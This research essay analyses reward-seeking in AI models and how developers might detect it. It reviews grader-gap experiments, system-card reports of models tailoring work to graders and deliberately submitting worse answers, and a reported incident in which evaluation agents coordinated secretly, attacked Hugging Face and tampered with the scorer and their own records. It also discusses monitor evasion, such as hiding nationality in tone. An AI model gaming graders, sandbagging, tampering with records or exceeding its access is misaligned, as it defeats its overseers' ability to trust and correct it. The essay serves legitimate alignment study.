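Each column gives a valid ordering, but no two columns give the same one. The agent that wants a lasting checkout is the least harmful in the first two columns and the most harmful in the third. The expected harm of a goal therefore depends on what the agent can reach, how capable it is and how long it thinks the episode lasts, which makes it a result of the analysis rather than a property of the referent. Calculating it also requires much of the information the separate rankings record, such as how easily the agent can change the register and whether its goal outlasts the task.

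The numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect real changes of this kind. Capability is the clearest case:

- A reward-seeker and a kludge that exploits faulty tests may behave alike today, but *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that they would diverge if both became far more capable, because only the reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward.
- An influence-seeker that wants to avoid notice may do nothing very dangerous while it is weak. Redwood Research considers it likely to take over once it can do so with confidence, because nobody can then remove it.
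- A reward-seeker that monitors another copy of itself may stop reporting misbehaviour once the misbehaviour becomes too subtle for developers to recognise, because it would then expect no reward for the report.

The kind of harm also changes as systems become more capable. For early systems, Redwood Research worries most about what it calls Potemkin work, which looks good wherever someone might check it and is poor elsewhere. This could damage safety research more than capabilities research, because experiments and benchmarks give quicker feedback on capability. Much more capable fitness-seekers might take power by force because that had become the most reliable way to get what they wanted, even if it would take few resources to provide. A model with a short-range goal can therefore do a lot of harm early on through careless work, at a stage when a model with a long-range goal might still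 work carefully.

Training can also change the horizon without anyone intending it. Redwood Research describes a company that keeps training its AI during deployment and rewards each action for its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment. The AI might come to see the whole deployment as one episode. If the AI is a reward-seeker, this could raise its expected harm even though it still wants only "reward on the episode".

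Small additions to a goal can matter too. A reward-seeker that also cares slightly about long-term power would probably still accept an honest offer of reward for misbehaving, so that test wouldn't distinguish it from a pure reward-seeker. But Redwood Research thinks it might sabotage work on later models when the risk of being caught is low, since it would lose almost no reward by doing so.

The calculation also requires choosing how to combine chance and damage. Someone who cared only about the worst possible outcome would rank all three goals equally in the last column, because each could lead to the seizure of the computers. Ranking AI agents by ability raises the same issue. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that a different rule for weighing results can change which agent ranks first, and that close positions on public leaderboards often don't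 establish that one agent is better than another.

### What a partial order keeps

A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. For the five referents, a natural rule is to put one before another only if all three rankings do. With the register closed, this gives:

- score before the rater's verdict, and the rater's verdict before working software
- score before the specification
- register before the specification

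The register then cannot be ranked against the score, the rater's verdict or the software, and the specification cannot be ranked against the rater's verdict or the software. Of the 120 possible orderings of the five referents, nine are consistent with this partial order. The number falls to three when the agent can write to the register.

Choosing among those lines means deciding how much each ranking counts, and combining the rankings into a single number hides this decision. If all three count equally, the register's average rank is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2.0 and the rater's verdict averages 3.0, so the register comes first. If influence counts three times as much as each of the others, the register averages 2.8 and the rater's verdict 2.6, so the rater's verdict comes first. Depending on the weights, the register can finish anywhere from first to fourth, while the score always finishes first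 or second.

*A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) found the same pattern in indexes of national wellbeing. One of its ten countries, which had a high income and very poor environmental performance, ranked first under a method that let the one offset the other. It ranked last or nearly last under most of the methods that limit such compensation. Countries with balanced results moved by at most two places. The register has a similarly unbalanced profile, which its average rank of 2.0 does not show.

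A partial order needs no weights and no common scale, as the survey *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024) points out. It also avoids converting ranks into quantities, which can introduce inconsistencies of its own. (Averaging treats the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between third and fourth, although the table of steps gives no support for that.)

Pairs such as the register and the rater's verdict are unranked because the rankings conflict, not because causal distance, steps and years lack a common unit. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejects this second kind of explanation in *Reason and Justice* (2016), where he notes that someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without measuring both in the same unit. The register likewise comes before the specification without a common unit, because every ranking puts it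 first.

Being unranked is also different from being tied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with what the philosopher Ruth Chang named the Small Improvement Argument. It may seem that neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a clarinettist is better than the other. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, yet it doesn't seem to. Similarly, if the register and the rater's verdict were tied, making the rater slightly easier to persuade, in 9 steps instead of 10, would put the rater's verdict first. It doesn't, because the register is still closer to the update and shorter-lived.

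Sen distinguishes tentative gaps in an ordering, which more information might close, from gaps that remain after people have taken their reasoning as far as it will go. The gap between the specification and the rater's verdict is partly tentative, because learning how long the shop's request would stay in force might settle their order. This gives some support to the view, held by some philosophers, that any two things are comparable and that apparent gaps come from our ignorance or from vague words. But no such fact would settle the order of the closed register and the rater's verdict, since their ranks are already clear and the rankings still conflict.

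Someone could close that gap by choosing a purpose, such as preventing harm to the shop over the next month, and working out the expected harm. This is compatible with the partial order. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers often treat a comparison as relative to some consideration, so two careers might be comparable in financial security but not in the sense of purpose they bring. If the purpose changes to preventing harm over ten years, someone who kept the three ranks can use them to work out a new order, instead of starting again as they would with only the one-month score.

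Unranked pairs don't prevent a decision either. Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better, though either would have been a sensible choice. Suppose a developer wants to begin with whichever referent is nearest the reward end of the line. While the register is closed, nothing comes before either the register or the score, so the developer can reasonably begin with either of them, but not with the specification. If a bug opens the register, the register comes before all the others, and the developer should begin there.

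## Finding out which referent a model pursues

To use any of these orderings on a real model, developers have to know what its goal is about, and the record of its training can't tell them. Suppose the shop's agent completes 10,000 tasks whose tests are all accurate. Wanting a high score and wanting working software lead to the same actions on every one of them. Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of the two goals once someone has seen those actions:

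P(score | actions) / P(software | actions) = [P(score) / P(software)] × [P(actions | score) / P(actions | software)]

The last factor is 1, so the developers are exactly as unsure after the 10,000 tasks as they were before. A faulty test would distinguish between the two goals, but developers repair the faulty tests they know about and can't learn anything from those they haven't noticed.

### The box and the camera

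The idealised agent in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* has the same problem, because it must work out its own goal from what it observes. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a simple version. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera and tries to make the number as high as possible. Its past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number that reached the camera.

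The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number the box shows or the number the camera sees by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If the box shows 0.6, the agent still receives 1, so the reward follows the camera. No experiment could have shown otherwise, because everything the agent learns about its goal arrives through the camera. The agent now has a reason to keep a 1 in front of the lens forever, and to spend all the energy it can get on protecting the camera from accidents and people. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would leave no energy for humans to live on.

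Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022) sets out the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up explanations of how its environment works, including where reward comes from.
- It understands the costs and benefits of finding out which explanation is right, and acts on them rationally.
- It has no large built-in bias against explanations that involve the physical signal.
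- A test that separates the explanations is possible and cheap.
- If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

Whether the test is worth running depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gets 0.6 per step, that it gives up one step's reward to run the test, and that it gives the camera explanation a 1% chance. If that explanation is right, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 on every later step. With 1,000 steps left, the test gains 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4 on average, which is more than the 0.6 given up, so a rational agent runs it. With ten steps left, the test gains only 0.04 on average, so the agent doesn't run it. Cohen accepts that the assumption that testing is worthwhile is in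 serious doubt for short-sighted agents, but expects many organisations to want agents that plan over long periods.

Cohen also accepts that the assumption about bias would fail for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards. "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a much simpler explanation than one involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. But an agent that does useful work in the economy usually has to model the real world anyway, so it needs little extra detail to describe the memory cell.

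### Knowing about reward and wanting it

The main objection is that an agent can understand where reward comes from without wanting it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is better understood as something that changes an agent than as a description of what it should want. In the Alignment Forum discussion of Cohen's essay, one commenter described a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation. The monk may refuse them because such a strong reward would change what the monk cares about.

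Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. One example is a system that is repeatedly placed in unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence of what counts as success and pursue whatever produces it. Once it finds that this works, it should at least consider doing the same elsewhere. Its deeper reason for pursuing reward doesn't matter much to Cohen, who argues that if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, anyone could predict his arrest without knowing why he was doing it.

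The video game example shows that a very capable agent must be able to pursue a score when the task calls for it, but not that the agent would cover the camera when it knew its designers wanted a better world. People also play for points without organising their lives around them. Cohen's explanation is that we have innate drives that reward never taught us, so we have less reason to treat reward as the purpose of everything. The commenter thought this misread Turner and Quintin Pope, whose account of the brain already includes genetically built reward circuits.

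The argument also applies most directly to an agent that keeps learning what its goal is while it acts. Cohen grants that an agent that has stopped learning can't run the experiment, though few developers may want to give up continual learning. A language model whose weights no longer change might keep whichever goal it learned in training. For such a model, the argument explains why rewards alone couldn't have steered training toward the box rather than the camera, but not which one the model ended up pursuing.

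Even an attempt to seize the reward process wouldn't show which referent a model pursues. Pope pointed out that almost any agent might want to control the button that delivers its reward, if only to stop other people from using it to change the agent's values.

A similar puzzle in philosophy, called the distality problem, is how to decide which link in a causal chain a representation is about. When a frog sees a fly, light from the fly forms a pattern on the frog's retina, the pattern triggers a brain state, and the frog shoots out its tongue. The brain state correlates with both the fly and the pattern of light, so it isn't obvious why it should be about the fly rather than the pattern. Fred Dretske suggested looking for a second route from the fly to the brain state. If the frog could also detect flies by their buzzing, the same brain state would sometimes occur without the pattern of light,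 and the two routes would have the fly in common. A sceptic can still answer that the state is about "this light or that sound". Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the corresponding problem for an AI whose designers want an apricot on a plate. They intend the AI to have only one way to receive the reward percept, but a capable enough AI has others.

### What reward hacking shows

Reward hacking is common, but it doesn't by itself show that a model wants reward. Turner argues that the term covers both specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers into the code, and reward optimisation, in which a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Turner holds that nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming. A coding agent that hard-codes answers may want reward, but it may also just want the tests to pass, or have picked up a habit that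 worked.

The models that Denison and colleagues trained on exploitable rewards later edited their own reward function, but only in a tiny fraction of trials. Turner takes this low rate as support for the view that models mostly don't care about the reward signal. The rare cases still matter because the models generalised to tampering without being directly trained to do it, but they fall far short of showing a reliable preference for reward.

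A clearer test would make a model choose between reward without the finished task and the finished task without reward. Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that both chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal itself. Turner is less confident of this than in 2022. Language models now start reinforcement learning with a concept of reward, and their training text includes many descriptions of AIs that want it, so they may already have reward-seeking thoughts that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

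Asking a model what it is pursuing, or reading its reasoning, doesn't settle the question. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in stories. It might also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

### Signs that models think about their graders

Models reason about graders, sometimes without writing that reasoning down. Højmark and colleagues collect evidence from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models. Early in training, snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their work to it. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.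 Claude Mythos Preview accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

The evidence from Claude Fable 5 is stronger, because Anthropic intervened instead of only observing. The model's internal activity distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from those that weren't, and this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. So the representation helped produce the behaviour that training rewarded. It could have done this in a model that wanted reward for its own sake, or in one that only used the grader to work out what the task required.

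*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have come without stated reasoning about graders. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

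### Changing what a model believes

The team from Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted a measure that didn't depend on what a model wrote about its motives. If a model cares what the grader rewards, then changing its beliefs about the grader should change what it does. The researchers could have put the new belief in the prompt, but a capable model may distrust it or recognise a test. One model in their trials sided with users over a visible grader because it reasoned that the real graders would reward this.

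They used synthetic document finetuning instead. A language model writes thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false claim as true, and the model under study then trains on them as it once trained on ordinary text. The roughly 4,600 documents for each claim described only what somebody preferred, never how an AI behaved, so that the model would have no example to imitate.

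The claims were about three minor choices of coding style with no right answer: whether to build a Python list with a loop or a compact form called a comprehension, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop at once.

Early trials exposed a problem with instilling one belief at a time. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them to please the users. One model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, and decided that the leadership must support EU law. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy, the grader G prefers a feature f and a rival authority D prefers its opposite, ¬f. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the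 two copies produce f:

grader gap = rate(f | G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate(f | G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

A model that uses comprehensions 90% of the time whatever it believes has a gap of zero. A positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative gap means it follows the rival. The rivals were the users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU regulation that served as a control, since models have little reason to think about it while coding.

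For most comparisons the team used log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of plain rates. Log-odds still show a strong preference when a model already used a feature nearly all the time. Moving from 98% to 99%, for example, halves the number of exceptions. In log-odds this is a change of 0.70, compared with 0.41 for a move from 50% to 60%.

### The grader gap in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four authorities in six pairs, with three features and two directions per pair, which required 36 altered copies of each checkpoint. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little.

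That contrast matters because a later checkpoint might be better at absorbing documents, or might reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them, and either change would tend to affect the other authorities too. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a test about promises, though the evidence was mixed on a set of ethical dilemmas and on longer programming exercises.

The team then replaced coding style with honesty. In one copy the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other copy the two were reversed. The first test makes the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needs the tool to finish. The share of runs in which it broke the promise was:

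| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to how often it broke the promise before reading any of the documents. Telling it that the grader rewarded finishing changed little, but telling it that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep the promise. This would be expected if the model had already assumed that the grader rewarded finishing. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the model noted that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but it decided that its score would depend on the tests and broke the promise.

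In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. Honest behaviour in a safety test may therefore depend on the model's belief that somebody is marking it for honesty.

### Checking the measure

A gap is informative only if it reflects what a model cares about, so the researchers tested the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this more to that version's training than to the measure, because the original model already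 favoured the grader and the training to please users was the least successful of the three.

For a more independent check, Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. The grader gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three rivals, rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The larger rise in gpt-oss-120b fits Redwood's separate impression that it had learned to hack more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5 had.

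The documents about list comprehensions had nothing to do with editing test files. If the hackers had learned only to edit test files, the documents should have affected them no more than the originals. The rise from 33 to 86 is evidence against the most modest reading of reward hacking, that a model has only picked up a narrow habit. It doesn't undermine Turner's main point, because a model can care a great deal about what a grader prefers without caring about the number that reaches the weight update.

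### What the grader gap leaves open

"Grader" in these experiments covers several of the five referents, because the documents describe only an automatic process that scores code. A model whose goal is a high number in the register, a high score from the reward model or a rater's approval has a reason to write what the grader favors. A kludge that includes a habit of pleasing whoever marks the work might lead to the same behavior. The gap can therefore show that a model's goal is nearer to the scoring process than to the users, but not where in that process it lies.

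The method doesn't separate reward-seekers from schemers, so a gap of 86 points is also compatible with a goal that ends when the score arrives and with one that extends decades ahead.

A further worry about the method is that its conclusions concern the original model, but the measurements come from copies trained on millions of words of fiction. The documents contained only claims about preferences, and the checks on known models mostly gave the right answers, which is somewhat reassuring. But the team didn't compare the originals and the copies broadly on unrelated tasks, so other changes could have contributed to the gaps. A gap of zero would also be hard to interpret, because models sometimes failed to recall the documents while working, even when they could answer direct questions about them. The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly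 on short programming tasks.

### The July 2026 break-in

An unplanned incident provides a different kind of evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds obtained data from it.

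Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to produce the correct string for any of their tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it and would fail them for cheating. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared resources.

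An agent whose goal was the right answer could have stopped once it had the string, and one that cared about the task as written could have reported that it was impossible. Putting so much effort into dealing with the scorer makes more sense if the goal was a passing score. OpenAI hadn't implemented the check the agents feared, so they were acting on a false belief about the scorer. Behaviour also followed beliefs about the scorer in the experiments on o3, but here there was no second group with the opposite belief for comparison.

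This was an evaluation, and a passing score may not have led to any weight update. One forum commenter on the investigation asked how much reinforcement learning there was. If there was none, the score had no effect on reinforcement, like the copy of the reward in the log file. The agents may not have known this, or may have learned in training to pursue scores habitually. Greenblatt notes that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but the investigation didn't cover that period or the causes of the behaviour.

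The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work, mostly because they expected the scorer to read those records. METR found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, which makes them look less like schemers hiding from their developers. However, human investigators relied on some of the same records.

Cooperation between the runs is harder to interpret. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments meant to help the group learn about the scorer. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. An agent that pursues only its own reward has no reason to do this. This looks more like the behavior of a beyond-episode reward-seeker, which treats other copies' reward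 as its own.

But the agents that volunteered often had little to lose. The group recruited agents that had already seen a forbidden answer, and so expected to fail, and agents near the end of their runs. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If an agent expects no reward regardless of what it does, even a slight interest in other runs is enough to make it help them. Some may also have hoped the group's discoveries would rescue their own score, or may have copied the way people behave in teams. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part.

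METR's evidence consists mostly of messages and written reasoning, so Turner's caution about stated motives applies. The investigators couldn't question the internal OpenAI model that did most of the work, and they had to use other AI agents to read much of the material. The incident is good evidence that agents will go to extraordinary lengths for a score, but weaker evidence about whether they valued the score for its own sake, or whose score they valued.

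### What a test would have to vary

To place a model on the ranking by causal distance, a test would have to separate neighbouring links in the scoring process. The synthetic documents could describe a known fault that makes the register store a high number for loops while the reward model gives high scores to comprehensions. Other documents could describe a similar conflict between the reward model and the live rater, or between the rater and the written task. The five referents make ten pairs, so testing every pair with three features and two directions would take 60 altered copies of each checkpoint, compared with the 36 that Højmark and colleagues used.

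Testing for goals downstream of reinforcement requires another change, to the model's beliefs about what a score leads to. Suppose a model comes to believe that the scores on certain tasks go into a file and never affect training. If it wants the score itself, it should pursue the score as before. If it wants influence or long-term power, it should lose interest in the score, unless it thinks people will read the file when they decide which model to deploy. The documents used to change its beliefs would have to rule out that possibility too. Members of the Apollo team have suggested a version of this test, which varies whether a model believes that graders have any power over what it wants in the long run.

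For manipulability, the test should keep the model's beliefs about everyone's preferences fixed and change how much effort influence takes. In the double-charging task, an honest repair takes 40 steps. The developers could build isolated copies of the task in which overwriting the register takes 2, 20 or 200 steps. An agent that wants a high number in the register should switch to overwriting it when that takes fewer steps than the honest repair, while an agent that wants a working checkout should make the repair regardless. The developers should also vary the difficulty of the repair, since Wu and Tang's models returned to tampering when honest reward was scarce. A useful control, serving the same purpose as EU law did for Højmark and colleagues, would be a way to change the logged copy in equally few steps. If the agent edits the log just as often, knowing that this has no effect on training,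 it may only be trying whatever it can easily change.

Testing for persistence requires varying when the reward arrives and which run receives it. The July agents were poor subjects for this because so many expected to fail. A better test would give an agent a task it can do and let it choose between finishing the task for an expected reward of 0.9 and giving up that reward to raise the rewards of ten other copies from 0.2 to 0.5 each. An agent that wants reward for this episode would finish the task. An agent that counts every copy's reward as its own would abandon it, because the copies would gain 3.0 in total, for a net gain of 2.1. Repeating the test with ten unrelated models in place of the copies would show whether the agent was just being helpful.

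The test should also vary how long the agent believes the episode lasts, because an agent that expects a single reward after a year has reasons to plan ahead even if its goal ends with the episode. Keeping the 0.9 doesn't prove that the agent's goal is short-range, because a schemer that suspected a test might also keep it to hide from the developers that it cared about its other copies. To catch this, the researchers would have to vary what the agent believes about who will see its choice and whether training will respond to it.

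## Safety measures that help on one ranking and hurt on another

Developers can try to make a model safer before they know exactly what its goal is about. They can try to catch reward-seekers, put the reward out of reach, shorten the model's horizon, change its instructions, or accept that it wants reward and give it some. These measures tend to improve a model's position on one of the three rankings, but several worsen its position on another.

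### Honest tests

In an honest test, developers tell a model the truth about its situation and offer it reward for behaving badly. Redwood Research describes a version that gives the model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container. The developers then check whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

In an example with invented numbers, the shop's agent gets a reward of 0.8 for an honest repair and 1 for overwriting the register. A reward-seeker whose goal ends with the episode should overwrite the register, even if it knows that the developers will then withdraw the agent. An influence-seeker should choose the honest repair if that gives it a 90% chance of deployment and overwriting gives it a 5% chance. An agent that wants high reward for all its later copies should also choose the honest repair, although its goal is about the same register as the reward-seeker's.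 Honest tests therefore sort models largely by how far into the future their goals extend.

The agent also has to believe the offer. It may suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train against what it did. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that they will keep their word, and expects nothing otherwise, overwriting the register is worth only 0.7 to it, so it does the repair. Developers could build a record of keeping such promises, or train the model to trust them, but Redwood Research isn't sure that either would work. A model that has pursued reward throughout training might also find it natural to avoid a reward that would get the model withdrawn, and it would then act like an influence-seeker even though it wasn't one before.

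How developers use the results matters as much as the test. Suppose they have 100 trained models: 60 reward-seekers, 10 influence-seekers or schemers, and 30 with the intended goals. The offer tempts 54 of the reward-seekers and none of the others. If the developers discard those 54, the test has clearly helped, because the share of models with the intended goals rises from 30% to 65%, although the share of influence-seekers and schemers also rises, from 10% to 22%.

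Suppose the developers train the 54 models until they decline the offer. Perhaps 18 of them acquire the intended goals, while the other 36 learn to distrust the offer or start to care about being deployed. All 100 models now pass the test, so it can't identify the 52 that still have the wrong goals. The training has also pushed some of those goals further downstream.

This can happen even if nobody trains on the test directly. Developers who check the results throughout training, and adjust the set-up until no model accepts, are also selecting for models that decline. Redwood Research describes these developers as being in a triple bind, where they can deploy a visibly misaligned model, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors. Redwood recommends keeping some high-quality checks of the model's work out of training. If the model cheated on those checks, developers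 could still tell that something was wrong, though not which goal was behind it.

The case for honest tests rests mostly on reasoning about idealised agents. A model deliberately made to seek reward would be a natural subject for a trial, and *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic has created such a version of Claude for research.

### Securing the reward channel

If a bug lets the agent write to the register, the obvious response is to fix the bug. The developers should also stop the agent from editing the tests and the reward model. These precautions remove the easiest exploits, but they don't change the agent's goal.

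An agent that wants a high number in the register will then look for the next easiest route, which is the 4-step shortcut that fools the reward model. An agent that wants the live rater's approval never needed the register, so it can persuade the rater as easily as before. An agent that wants high reward for its later copies also has a reason to persuade the rater, because the rater's verdicts shape the reward model that will score those copies.

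Developers could penalise each new trick as they discover it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this patching and point out that it works only for behaviour the overseer can detect. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A scanner would probably catch the malicious code, but training the agent against the scanner might teach it to evade detection by compressing the code. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

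Closing the register may also remove evidence. An attempt to seize control of the reward is one of the more visible signs of a reward-seeker, and an agent that knows it can't succeed may never try. Leaving the register open in an isolated copy of the task, as an honest test does, would preserve some of that evidence without exposing the real register.

### Shortening the horizon with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its return, which includes later rewards. MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

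MONA credit = rₜ + approvalₜ

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A MONA agent can therefore learn a long plan if the overseer can see why each step is useful, but it gains nothing by setting up a trick that works only later.

Suppose that the coding agent first writes tests and then writes code, and that its reward for the code depends on passing its own tests. The numbers below are invented, and later rewards count in full:

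| Tests the agent writes | Approval of the tests | Later reward for the code | Ordinary credit for the tests | MONA credit for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easy. MONA favours thorough ones.

Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. An evaluator checked whether the model's tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The ordinarily trained model learned to write correct tests that were too simple, earned high rewards, and produced code that did badly on better tests it had never seen. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. A given step earned the same reward under both training methods, which differed only in how they assigned credit.

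In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. Its decisions became much worse when the researchers changed the nationality labels, while the MONA model's decisions hardly changed.

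The third experiment used a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, earning the reward twice. Using the project's released data, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports how often a small neural network did each:

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
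|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control the present state and reward and all later ones, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. By the third ranking, this is a large improvement in what training encourages.

The improvement worsens manipulability, because the overseer's opinion now replaces the evidence that later outcomes would have provided. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that its action will turn out well. In the table above, a persuasive note about the virtues of simple tests might raise the approval of trivial tests from 0.7 to 0.9, and the MONA agent would then write trivial tests too.

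Developers can rely less on the overseer's opinion by basing approval on results, but this can undo MONA's protection. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a frozen model finish each application and using the outcome as the approval. The agent went back to encoding nationality in its tone, and the frozen model picked up the signal. If approval depends on what the agent itself goes on to achieve, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers who want the short horizon therefore have to trust someone's prediction of how an action will turn out.

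The approval could come from a trained network, which would be cheaper than a human. Heath trained networks to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Because the agents mostly failed at the task, which was to push a box into a hole, the results are weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

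MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected answers, and it may prevent agents from learning good plans that no human understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. An overseer would probably not have approved it. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and intend it for much more capable ones.

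Short-sighted credit assignment also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted goal. According to Redwood Research, MONA favours agents that care only about the return on the current action over agents that care about the whole episode, but it can equally produce a kludge. A model that already had a long-range goal could keep it if the goal didn't reduce the approval it received.

### Asking for the behaviour that training rewards

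Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the flawed reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction that explicitly asks for the behaviour they don't want the model to learn, and remove the instruction after training. For example, to keep a model from learning to cheat on tests, they tell it during training to hard-code the solution so that the tests pass.

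The faulty test in the double-charging task shows why this might work. With the ordinary request, an agent that follows its instructions passes eleven tests, and training strengthens whatever motive led other attempts to pass all twelve. If the request says to pass every test, including wrong ones, the obedient agent also passes all twelve, so training no longer favours a desire for reward over obedience. When the developers go back to the ordinary request, the agent should fix the checkout properly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this as changing the intended behaviour to fit what training rewards. In terms of causal distance, the change puts "code that matches the request" back on the path to reinforcement.

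MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's real training environments could become badly misaligned in other ways. When they applied the method by presenting the cheating as acceptable during training, this wider misalignment fell by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. Wichers and colleagues tested the method in supervised training, where a model learns from example answers, and found that the best prompts were those that drew out the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training.

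Later work found that the protection can be incomplete:

- *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a prompt telling them that they were malicious and evil. The copies still showed misalignment when a later prompt was harmless, such as one asking for a direct, honest assistant.
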